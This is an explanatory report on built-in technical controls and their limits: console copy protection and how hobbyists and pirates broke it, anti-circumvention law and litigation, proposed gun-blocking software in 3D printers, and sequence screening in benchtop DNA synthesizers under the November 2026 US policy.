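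Good engineering was probably only part of the reason the Xbox One's protection lasted. Hobbyists who want to run their own programs have broken many consoles, and pirates have then used their work. From 2016, Microsoft gave these hobbyists most of what they wanted by letting anyone with a cheap developer account switch an ordinary Xbox One into a mode that runs home-made software. Most of the console's games also came out on PC, where pirates often had an easier target. We can't tell how long the same hardware would have lasted if it had been the only place to play popular games.

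The Nintendo Switch had a similar flaw with a much worse outcome. In April 2018, about a year after its release, independent researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its main chip, which Nintendo had bought from Nvidia. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by then and couldn't repair any of them with an update. It corrected the chip in units made from about the middle of that year, but the older ones will remain vulnerable for as long as they work.

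The Switch flaw was also easy to reuse. Within months, a group called Team Xecuter was selling an inexpensive packaged bypass that required no particular skill. In 2020 it began selling modchips for the corrected consoles, although buyers had to fit these inside the machine or pay someone to do it. The Switch and the Xbox One both had an unrepairable flaw in the root of trust, and the main practical difference was how much work other owners had to do to exploit it.

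### Exclusion from online services

Even after somebody defeats the protection, a console maker can refuse online service to a console that shows signs of tampering, because modern consoles identify themselves when they connect to the maker's network. In November 2009 Microsoft banned a large number of modified Xbox 360s, up to a million by press estimates, from its online service. Nintendo does the same with the Switch, and in 2025 it began banning Switch 2 consoles whose owners had used cartridges that can hold copied games.

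A ban doesn't restore the embedded control, so the modified console still plays copied games, but it can no longer play online or download from the shop. For many owners that is a bigger loss than the price of a few games, especially since the ban can be permanent and applies to the machine itself. Some pirates keep one console for copied games and another for online play, but buying a second console removes much of the saving.

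Bans can also hurt the wrong person. Owners can sell a banned console to someone who doesn't know it's banned, as buyers of used Switch 2 consoles reported in 2025. A company can reduce the problem by allowing appeals, but then it has to work out who is telling the truth.

This second line of control works only if the owner wants something the company still provides. It is strong for online games but nearly useless for games people play alone. Someone who runs an open-weight AI model on their own computer doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer has nothing to withdraw.

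### What the law bans

Companies have also asked legislators to make bypassing copy protection illegal. The main American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, bans bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately bans making or distributing tools for doing so. Both bans can apply even if nobody makes an illegal copy. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue, and violating either ban deliberately for profit is a crime that carries up to five years in prison for a first offence.

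The law contains permanent exemptions for making programs work together, for encryption research and for security testing, all with detailed conditions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones. Since 2015 these have covered good-faith security research and the repair of cars and tractors, and later ones added the repair of phones and home appliances. In 2021 the Librarian allowed people to bypass a console's protection to replace a broken disc drive, as long as they restore the protection afterwards.

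The temporary exemptions cover only the act of bypassing a lock. A farmer may do this to repair a tractor, but the exemption doesn't let anyone sell the farmer a tool for it. In practice, only people who can bypass the lock themselves, or who have access to someone who can, are able to use the exemption.

Researchers have complained about the DMCA from the beginning. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that he might face legal action if his team presented a paper on weaknesses in a music watermark. The team withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another conference a few months after the withdrawal. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exemption for people who test generative AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office had concluded that the DMCA did not cause most of the obstacles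 they faced, such as companies closing their accounts.

European law has a similar structure. A 2001 directive requires EU countries to ban both knowingly circumventing technical protection and trading in tools for doing so. It says that these bans shouldn't hinder research into cryptography, but leaves much of the detail to national law. The rules for ordinary computer programs are narrower and ban trade in tools whose sole intended purpose is circumvention. They also let a lawful user decompile a program, within limits, to make other software work with it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors, subject to any conditions in the contract.

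The Court had considered consoles in 2014, when Nintendo sued PC Box, an Italian company that sold devices for running other software on Nintendo's consoles. The Court ruled that the law can protect a lock partly in the console and partly in the game. But it told national courts to ask whether a less restrictive lock would have worked as well, and what people actually use the devices for.

These laws protect copyright, so they might not protect a lock whose purpose is safety. In 2004 an American appeals court refused to let Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers, use the DMCA against a company that sold compatible remote controls. The court required a connection between the bypass and copyright infringement. A legislator who wanted to ban bypassing safety controls would be wise to do so in a separate law.

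### Did the law slow distribution?

The first big test came in January 2000, when film studios sued the hacker magazine 2600 for putting the DeCSS program on its website. The magazine's lawyers argued, among other things, that CSS was too weak to count as an effective lock. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this in August 2000 and ordered the magazine to stop distributing the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

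The program was already on hundreds of other websites. Kaplan recognised that his order might do little to contain it, but he didn't want to reward people for spreading an illegal tool so quickly that no court could stop them. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen over his part in the program, and courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

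A second American case gives better evidence about the distribution of DeCSS. The body that licensed CSS sued Andrew Bunner, one of many people who posted the program, for revealing a trade secret. In 2004, after lawyers had tried for more than four years to suppress DeCSS, a California appeals court lifted the order against him because so many people had already published it that there was probably no secret left to protect.

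The law had much more effect on companies that traded openly. 321 Studios, an American company, sold about a million copies of its DVD-copying software before courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed that year. In 2009 a judge blocked RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer, even though the saved copies were also locked. People could still find free programs for copying DVDs, but they couldn't buy one from an established American company. SlySoft kept selling its Blu-ray software from Antigua until 2016, and its developers continued under a new name.

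American authorities announced charges against three members of Team Xecuter in October 2020, more than two years after the group began selling its Switch bypass. One of them, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2022 and agreed to pay Nintendo millions of dollars. The prosecution disrupted the group's business, but cheap modchips from other sources were available within a year or so of the sentence.

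Denuvo is suing the game cracker voices38 over 26 games, in a case filed in a California federal court in September 2026. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo couldn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement because it doesn't own the games, so it relies on the DMCA's rules against circumvention. The list of games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had released more cracks.

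About two weeks later DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the newer bypasses, reportedly disbanded, although the lawsuit wasn't against it. It had released bypasses for more than 60 games (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). If the reports are right, this is the clearest sign that a lawsuit can deter skilled people. But the existing bypasses could no longer be withdrawn, and Sobiraj mentions a forum user who thought others could take over the work without much difficulty.

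Denuvo hasn't identified voices38. The court let it demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord had almost nothing, Reddit objected, and Valve's records for seven accounts pointed to several countries. In late November Denuvo asked for another 90 days. A few days earlier, someone using the name "v0ices38", with a zero, had announced voices38's latest crack on Reddit.

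## Gun-blocking software in 3D printers

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require 3D printers to include software that stops them from making guns. Copy-protection law, by contrast, punishes people for breaking locks that companies chose to install. Neither state's requirement has started, and possibly neither will, because each depends on somebody first deciding that the software is feasible.

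A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. Legislators worry about "ghost guns", homemade guns without serial numbers, which police struggle to trace and people can get without a background check. In an Associated Press article on New York's law, Lieb (2026) reports that police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The Justice Department report behind these figures doesn't include a count of 3D-printed guns.

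### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, Part C of the state budget, on May 27, 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as hardware, software or firmware that can keep a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it wouldn't produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. A copier copies everything except what it recognises as money, whereas a printer that meets this definition prints nothing until the algorithm has cleared it.

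Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the main body of a gun), other major components, and parts for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law's definition of "three-dimensional printer" also covers machines that cut material away, such as computer-controlled mills.

The legislature left the technical standard to a working group of experts and the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services. Three state bodies had 90 days to convene the group, which then has a year to recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against circumvention. The division has nine months after that to issue rules, and the sales ban starts a year after the rules are issued. If each step takes all the time allowed, the ban will start around May 2029. But if the group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until the group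 decides that it is.

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) forbids anyone to sell or deliver a printer in the state unless it has blocking technology. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can buy a printer without it if the attorney general approves. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and order restitution, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

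The law also sets a civil penalty of $5,000, but it applies to a "gun industry member" for each "qualified product". The enacted bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) defines both terms by reference to guns, ammunition, gun parts and gun files. Ordinary printer companies and their printers don't seem to fit these definitions, so the penalty probably won't apply to most of the companies the ban covers.

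Disabling the software is not an offence under Part C, but using the printer to manufacture a ghost gun is a felony. Part C also makes it a misdemeanor to give gun-making files to someone without both licences, with exceptions, such as when the sender reasonably believes that the recipient won't use them illegally. These offences took effect in August 2026, years before any printer has to block gun printing.

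### California's law and the role of ASTM

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2047 on September 26, 2026. Legislators had rewritten the bill so heavily that many published descriptions no longer match it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), defines blocking technology almost exactly as New York does, but applies it to firearms and machine-gun conversion devices.

The main difference is that in California, ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry, has to act first. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements. The sales ban starts a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July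 1, 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban will probably never start.

California's department therefore has to wait for ASTM to act, but it doesn't have to adopt the contents of ASTM's standard. It can add to the standard, use different definitions, or borrow from another state's rules, which in practice means New York's. Even if New York acts first, California still has to wait for ASTM.

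| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the requirements | Division of Criminal Justice Services, after a working group reports | Department of Justice, after ASTM publishes a standard |
| What would stop the ban | The working group finds blocking infeasible | ASTM publishes nothing by July 2029, or its standard doesn't show feasibility |
| Likely start of the sales ban | About May 2029 | Around 2030 to 2032 if the state uses all its time |
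| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths, with approval | Printers used only for entertainment props |
| Penalty for unlawful sales | Court orders and private lawsuits, plus $5,000 per product for gun businesses | None specified |
| Offence for an owner who disables the control | None | None |

In August 2026 the trade news site Fabbaloo reported that ASTM had no standard for gun-blocking software in 3D printers. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that it never will, because he thinks reliable detection is impossible. He may be too confident, since ASTM could publish a modest standard that sets an acceptable error rate. Such a standard would still have to demonstrate feasibility before California could act on it.

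Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reports that the August amendments also removed a $25,000 penalty and an exemption for industrial printers. The final text is not limited to consumer printers, though supporters still describe the law that way. It doesn't exempt licensed gunmakers either, although the department can add exceptions.

*California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, which is true for people who keep their printers. But neither state's text excludes used printers from the sales ban, so owners may have trouble legally reselling an old one. Lieb cites an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide, and every printer sold before the bans start will add to the number without blocking software.

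### How the software would recognise a gun part

A designer draws an object on a computer and saves its surface as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer divides the mesh into layers and turns them into instructions for the printer. In *Print Blocking Won't Work*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compares a typical printer to a computer-controlled hot glue gun. The instructions specify where the printer moves and when it pushes out plastic, but not what the object is. Even a simple rectangular part takes 173,490 lines of instructions in EFF's example.

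The detection software would compare each submitted design with a library of known gun parts and refuse anything too similar. New York's law lets the state build such a library, including scans of seized guns, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. Because the library would contain many working gun designs, the state must protect it against theft and misuse.

Physna, an Ohio company that develops software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the technology is "mature" and ready for this job. But someone still has to decide how closely a design must match a gun part before the software blocks it. Requiring a closer match blocks fewer harmless objects but misses more gun parts.

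EFF argues that many printers have far too little computing power to run the check themselves. One alternative is remote authorisation, which requires an internet connection and shows the server's operator everything the owner prints. The other is to put the check in the slicer and build printers that accept only jobs with the approved slicer's cryptographic signature. The designs can then stay on the owner's PC, but the check runs there too, and the owner has to use the manufacturer's slicer.

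### Why this is harder than recognising a banknote

Gun parts, unlike banknotes, carry no detectable mark, so the software can only judge them by their shape. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that even expensive engineering software can't determine what a part is for. A spring might belong in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult, and the safety switch on a gun looks much like a switch on a door.

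The legal definitions make this worse because they partly depend on purpose. New York's definition covers parts "designed and intended" for converting a weapon, but a mesh of triangles describes only a part's shape. The same design can also be legal for a licensed gunsmith and illegal for someone without a licence.

Gun designers also don't send their work to the state in advance, so the library will always be somewhat out of date.

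Weinberg attributes much of the success of banknote detection to a concentrated industry that sells closed machines, but desktop 3D printers descend from open-source designs, and most run open-source software that owners can read, change and replace. This makes local refusal especially weak. Manufacturers could lock their printers down, but customers might object. According to EFF's *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer*, complaints forced Bambu Lab, a large manufacturer, to make "accommodations" after it released updates that made it harder to use an open-source slicer.

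### Millions of honest print jobs

Even if blocking software were accurate, most of the jobs it refused would be legitimate, because so few jobs are gun parts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that owners run 20 million jobs a year on printers with the software, and that 2,000 of these are gun parts. If the software caught 90 percent of the gun parts and wrongly refused 1 percent of everything else, it would refuse 1,800 gun parts and about 200,000 legitimate jobs.

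| Invented example | Jobs | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gun parts | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Everything else | 19,998,000 | 199,980 |

Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be correct. If the software wrongly refused only 0.1 percent of legitimate jobs, about 8 percent of refusals would be correct. For half of refusals to be correct, it could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate job in 11,000.

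This looks less bad to an individual owner. Someone who prints 100 objects a year would lose one job a year on average at the 1 percent rate, and one every ten years at the 0.1 percent rate. But the mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly, because the software would probably refuse the same design every time. Most people might never see a mistake, while someone who makes film props, toys or pipe fittings might see them constantly.

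Neither law requires printers to report refused jobs to the police. If a later rule did, then at the 1 percent rate the police would receive about 111 false reports for every real one.

### The supporters' case

Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes supporters as betting that most would-be gunmakers, though not all, will give up if the printer refuses. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 New York that New York's law could be "a complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored California's bill, says eleven states already generally prohibit 3D-printed guns. Blocking software would help enforce those laws before a gun is made, when the police usually have no way of knowing about it.

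Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) lists recent cases in California. Police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, and 38 ghost guns, some printed, at the home of a convicted felon in Felton. These cases show that people who can't legally buy guns are printing them. They are weaker evidence that making printing harder would stop people, because someone who has made 27 guns might not give up after a printer refuses one job. A teenager who tries once out of curiosity would be more likely to give up, but such people rarely appear in police announcements.

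The national figures have a similar problem. EFF says that ghost guns often come from mass-produced kits sold online, and printer software wouldn't affect those. Supporters can reply that kits are becoming harder to get. A 2022 federal rule required serial numbers on them, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025, so more people may turn to printers. The Justice Department report found that criminals are increasingly using printed guns, though it didn't count them.

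### Objections and replies

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to find other ways to make guns. The friction argument is a partial answer to this objection. Manufacturers would also have to pay for the software and keep it up to date, which would be hardest for small companies. New York's shared library would reduce that cost somewhat.

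In July 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked major manufacturers to adopt blocking technology without waiting for laws to require it, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). Central banks got banknote detection into copiers in much the same way, but they could offer working software that almost never inconvenienced customers.

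EFF's objections are mostly about honest owners. Sending every design to a server could expose private work and trade secrets, and tying a printer to one slicer could leave its owner stranded if the manufacturer closes. EFF also expects other interests to want entries in the library, such as a toy company that wants to block copies of its characters. Farrar replies that there are no current plans to go beyond guns, and that supporters consider guns a uniquely strong case. This is only partly reassuring, because neither law forbids a manufacturer from using the same software to block other things. The privacy objection applies only if the software sends designs to a server, which neither law requires. EFF also objected that earlier proposals could make owners criminals for changing their own printer's software, but that objection doesn't apply to either final law.

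Gun-rights groups object to the goal as well as the method. John Commerford of the National Rifle Association told Lieb that homemade guns are an American tradition and that the measures restrict only people who follow the law. Supporters can reply that someone who follows New York's law wouldn't be printing an unlicensed gun anyway, and that licensed gunsmiths can buy unrestricted printers. If manufacturers put the software in every printer they sell, this reply is weaker in states where making a gun at home is legal. It is also unsettled whether gun-making files are constitutionally protected speech, which Farrar notes the Supreme Court didn't consider in its 2025 decision about kits.

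### What researchers have tested

Researchers have worked on parts of the problem for years. *C3PO* (2018) proposed two ways to recognise a gun early in a print: reconstructing the object from the printer's instructions, and watching it with three cameras inside the machine. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) assembled pictures in ten categories. Four were guns, and the other six included toy guns and other gun-like objects. This is a sensible first test, but sorting objects into ten known categories is much easier than checking whatever millions of people decide to print, especially when the law also covers individual parts.

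More recent work on design files often has a different purpose. *SAMS* (2026) looks for errors and sabotage in meshes, and mentions California's bill only as a related use that would require checking designs against known threats. Physna's software may well be good at finding similar parts in a company's catalogue, but a false match there only adds an irrelevant search result, while a false match on a printer stops someone's print job.

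There seems to be no published test of a complete system on a large sample of ordinary print jobs, so nobody knows how close the invented error rates above are to the real ones. There is also no public evidence on how long the software would last on printers whose owners can change it, or on how many people would give up after a refusal. Before the state writes any rules, New York's working group could measure the error rate by running the software on volunteers' designs without blocking any, and counting those it would have refused.

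## Sequence screening in benchtop DNA synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a sequence the user enters. The sequence is written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units, and the machine adds the units in that order. A computer works out the steps and a robotic part dispenses the chemicals. Biosecurity experts want these machines to block any *sequence of concern*, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin.

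Sequence screening is more established than gun-blocking software, because companies that sell DNA by mail already do it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. The newer problem is making the same check work on a machine the customer owns.

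### What the machines can make

Nearly all laboratories still order their DNA by mail. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a supplier offering a 12,000-letter piece for $7,500, with delivery in 40 business days. No benchtop machine could make a piece nearly that long. The older ones, on sale since the 1980s, made strands of fewer than 50 letters. The best of the new generation, DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200, cost $292,000 and reliably made strands of up to 120 letters. For the same money, a laboratory could place about 39 of those mail orders, without having to keep buying chemicals for a machine.

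A benchtop synthesizer offers speed and some privacy, since a laboratory can make short strands within hours without showing the sequence to a supplier. Joining many short strands into a long, accurate piece takes more skill and equipment. IFP therefore thought in 2024 that the machines were not yet helpful for making a whole genome.

IFP worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to predict how quickly this would change.

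| Question | Median forecast | 25th to 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First benchtop machine to make 5,000 letters | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First benchtop machine to make 10,000 letters | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Cheapest 5,000-letter machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 1,000 letters | 92 | 17 to 297 |
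| Machines sold worldwide that can make 5,000 letters | 54 | 11 to 172 |

None of these forecasts has reached its target date yet. DNA Script added distributors in 2026 but was still selling much the same kind of product. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) covers Latin America, Japan and South Korea, and SelectScience's *dna script expands on-demand dna synthesis in india* covers India. Both describe a machine that makes single-stranded DNA, and the first specifies short strands, made in hours. In 2024, Evonetix and Switchback Systems were promising machines that make gene-length DNA, without giving a price or a date, and neither company seems to have one on general sale. The forecasters expected this, but it is only weak evidence that they are right, because the market would look the same by now if progress were much slower than they thought.

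Mail-order suppliers have also kept improving. SelectScience's *IDT and Ansa expand access to complex DNA* reports that the two companies now sell complex, ready-to-use DNA through a single ordering system. IFP had warned that competition from established suppliers might hold benchtop machines back, since these suppliers sell near or below cost and can adopt the same advances. One of its forecasters doubted that many laboratories would pay for a 5,000-letter machine when they could easily buy shorter pieces and join them.

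If the forecasts are roughly right, regulators can act earlier on DNA synthesizers than they could on 3D printers. Millions of printers without blocking software already exist, but hardly any of the synthesizers that worry people most have been built.

### How software recognises a dangerous sequence

Software can compare the exact sequence in a DNA order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, whereas the mesh of triangles in a 3D-printing file doesn't show what the part is for. The US screening framework of 2024 defined sequences of concern fairly precisely. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence was of concern if its best match was a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists, unless an unregulated organism contained an identical sequence.

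Screening DNA sequences is still much harder than finding rings on a banknote. Dangerous organisms share a lot of DNA with harmless relatives, and suppliers don't fully agree on what to flag. AI design programs have added to the difficulty because they can now propose proteins that may work like a known toxin but have a different sequence.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on AI-reworked versions of hazardous proteins, divided into short fragments. The developers had recently updated all four programs to handle AI-designed sequences better. Two robustly detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

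That result is encouraging because the new American rules also start requiring screening at 50 letters. But the study tested software running as intended, so it doesn't show how the same software would perform inside a machine whose owner wants to get round it. The headline result also doesn't include how often the programs flag harmless orders.

Whether a flagged job is acceptable depends on who wants the DNA and why. Vaccine researchers, for example, have a legitimate need for pieces of dangerous viruses. When a mail-order company gets a match, its staff find out who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A benchtop machine has no staff, so it either refuses some legitimate work or needs a way to refer flagged jobs to someone who can judge them.

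### Where to put the check

The simplest design is local refusal, with the database stored on the machine. It works without a connection, and nobody outside the laboratory learns what the machine makes. However, the maker has to deliver each new entry to every machine, and an owner who stays offline keeps the old list. Sequences of the well-known pathogens are public, but some future entries may not be. American guidance from 2023 says the database must not be stored on the machine in a form that someone could extract, so the maker, like a film studio, has to hide a secret inside a product it has sold.

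Remote authorisation solves both problems by keeping the list on a server, whose operator can also refer doubtful jobs to a human reviewer. The machine still has to enforce the server's decision. Remote attestation could help, but IFP thinks the first generation of safeguards is unlikely to stop an attacker with both advanced skills and lasting access to the machine.

SecureDNA, a non-profit that screens DNA orders, has published a way to screen sequences without customers having to show them to the server. The machine divides the sequence into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a large number, *h*. It raises *h* to a secret random power, *r*, in a kind of arithmetic that nobody can feasibly reverse, and sends the result, *h*ʳ, to a group of key servers. These servers each hold only part of another secret, *k*, and together they send back *h*ʳᵏ. The machine then cancels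 out its own *r*, which leaves *h*ᵏ, and sends that to the server with the database. The database, which the machine never receives, holds every dangerous piece in the same scrambled form, so the server can detect a match but can't read the harmless pieces.

The third design is for laboratories that keep their machines offline. Someone submits the job to the server from another computer. If the server approves the job, it issues a digital certificate for that sequence, which a staff member carries to the machine on a small hardware token. The machine makes only what the certificate permits. According to IFP, SecureDNA has already implemented this design on benchtop devices.

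| | Database on the machine | Approval by a server | Signed permission carried to the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it protects best | The customer's sequences, and work without a connection | The list of dangerous sequences, and the ability to notice repeated attempts | The same, while keeping the machine off the network |
| How the list is updated | Machine by machine, if the owner accepts the update | Once, on the server | Once, on the server |
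| Who sees the sequence | Nobody outside the laboratory | The operator, unless the design scrambles the sequence first | The same |
| What happens after a refusal | Nothing outside the laboratory, and the owner can try again | The operator can ask questions, suspend the customer or alert the authorities | The same, because the refusal happens at the server |

Signed permission provides most of the benefits of a server without connecting the machine to anything. But the operator gets less information, because they can see what the server approved but not what the machine does afterwards. The control also depends more on the machine, which has to recognise a valid certificate and not run without one.

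### Why a refusal needs to reach somebody

A silent refusal is enough when someone tries to photocopy a banknote, but when someone asks a machine for part of a dangerous virus, the request may matter more than the refusal. A mail-order DNA company can investigate the request and tell the police. When an offline machine refuses, nobody else finds out, and the person can keep looking for another way. IFP points out that such a machine can't escalate its response to repeated attempts, so the worst that can happen to an attacker is that the machine stops working.

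The synthesizer could keep a log, but the log would stay in the same building as the person it might incriminate. Investigators who already suspect that laboratory could use the log, but it wouldn't help them work out which laboratory to suspect.

An isolated machine also can't detect an order that someone has split among several suppliers or machines. Each receives only its own part, which may look harmless or be too short to identify. Somebody has to compare the parts to recognise the whole, and a machine that shares no data can't contribute to that comparison. Better software on the machine doesn't help, because it still lacks the other parts of the order.

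Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. DNA suppliers interviewed for RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) said they had no established channel for telling authorities about worrying orders. They had contacts in Britain and the United States but knew of none for the EU, and they didn't know what happened after they made a report. Connecting thousands of synthesizers to a server won't accomplish much if the server's operator also has no established channel to authorities and doesn't know what happens to its reports.

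### Privacy, offline laboratories and cost

Supporters of on-device screening reasonably object to screening that requires an internet connection. A connected machine gives hackers a way in, and a company's unpublished sequences may be among its most valuable secrets. IFP notes that the market for one successful vaccine can be worth billions of dollars. Some secure facilities allow no internet connection, so requiring one would exclude them and might shrink the already small market for benchtop synthesizers.

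Scrambled screening and signed permission address much of this privacy concern, but the operator can still learn when a laboratory is running jobs. Flagged jobs also can't stay private indefinitely, because nobody can judge whether an order is legitimate without knowing what it is.

Dependence on the server is harder to eliminate through design. If the server fails or the organisation running it closes, the machine won't start. This could be a serious problem for a hospital that makes its own diagnostic tests. Manual review could also remove the main reason for buying the machine, which is speed. A two-day wait for approval hardly matters when DNA takes 40 days to arrive, but it is a long delay when the machine could finish the job the same afternoon.

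Screening is probably cheap compared with the machines. RAND assumed that checking whether a flagged order was legitimate would cost €100, and some companies told RAND they could screen a customer for about $20. These figures come mostly from the mail-order business. Benchtop makers would also have to pay for secure hardware, certification and years of software support, and they would have to spread those costs over perhaps a few hundred machines. There seems to be no good public estimate of the total.

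RAND estimates that compulsory screening in the EU would bring society net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, compared with €1.1 billion if only EU-funded researchers had to use suppliers that screen, and €193 million for voluntary guidance. These totals depend heavily on guesses about how likely rare disasters are and how many of them screening would prevent. Sentinel Bio, an organisation that promotes DNA screening, helped fund the study with a gift. The comparison between the options is more informative than the totals, and suggests that a rule tied to research funding would bring only about a quarter of the benefit of compulsory screening. The model covers misuse through commercial suppliers, so it provides little evidence of the value of screening built into a synthesizer.

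### The American policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which ties screening to research money, much like RAND's middle option. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish the list of these suppliers, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards for screening services and checks that the services meet them.

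Suppliers must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a verified screening service, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The earlier federal framework started with stretches of 200 nucleotides, and a move to shorter ones was planned for October 2026.

The benchtop rule is a form of remote authorisation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST will verify. A signed permission might well meet those conditions, but that depends on standards NIST still has to write.

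The 2024 framework had also asked for built-in screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) lists it as a duty for benchtop makers from October 13, 2026, and describes it as a required step before the machine makes anything. But according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement took about eighteen months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that the order created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. The replacement's main change for benchtop machines is that NIST will test the screening services, whereas the old framework relied mostly on suppliers' own statements of compliance.

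The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it should be fully in force around October 11, 2027. The policy doesn't apply to machines already in use. It encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that this leaves many existing machines open to misuse.

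Her criticism is fair, but the gap is smaller than the one in the 3D-printer laws. Most of the older machines make only very short strands. The capable ones matter more, and if the forecasts are even roughly right, laboratories will buy very few of them before October 2027. Buying back a few dozen machines would cost millions of dollars, a small sum for a government worried about pandemics. A buyback would get harder every year that makers sold capable machines without the control.

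Penalties under the policy can include immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The owner of the machine therefore has a reason to support the control, unlike a gamer who wants the protection on a console removed. This is unusual among the cases so far. A university that owns a synthesizer has hundreds of millions of dollars of research funding to protect, and it should worry about a student or employee using the machine after hours. Seals, passwords and locked doors work much better against that person than against an owner with a workshop and unlimited time.

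Neither the argument nor the policy applies to an owner who receives no federal money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. NTI expects some suppliers to screen all their customers anyway, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to bear the cost.

NIST may also struggle to carry out its duties under the policy, which depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without assured money. H.R. 3029, a bill that has reached the Senate, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50.

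### Bills in Congress and rules in Europe

In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which would cover the private market too. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA in the United States or makes or resells synthesis equipment. They would have to screen for sequences of concern and verify their customers. The government would test them at random intervals, and courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

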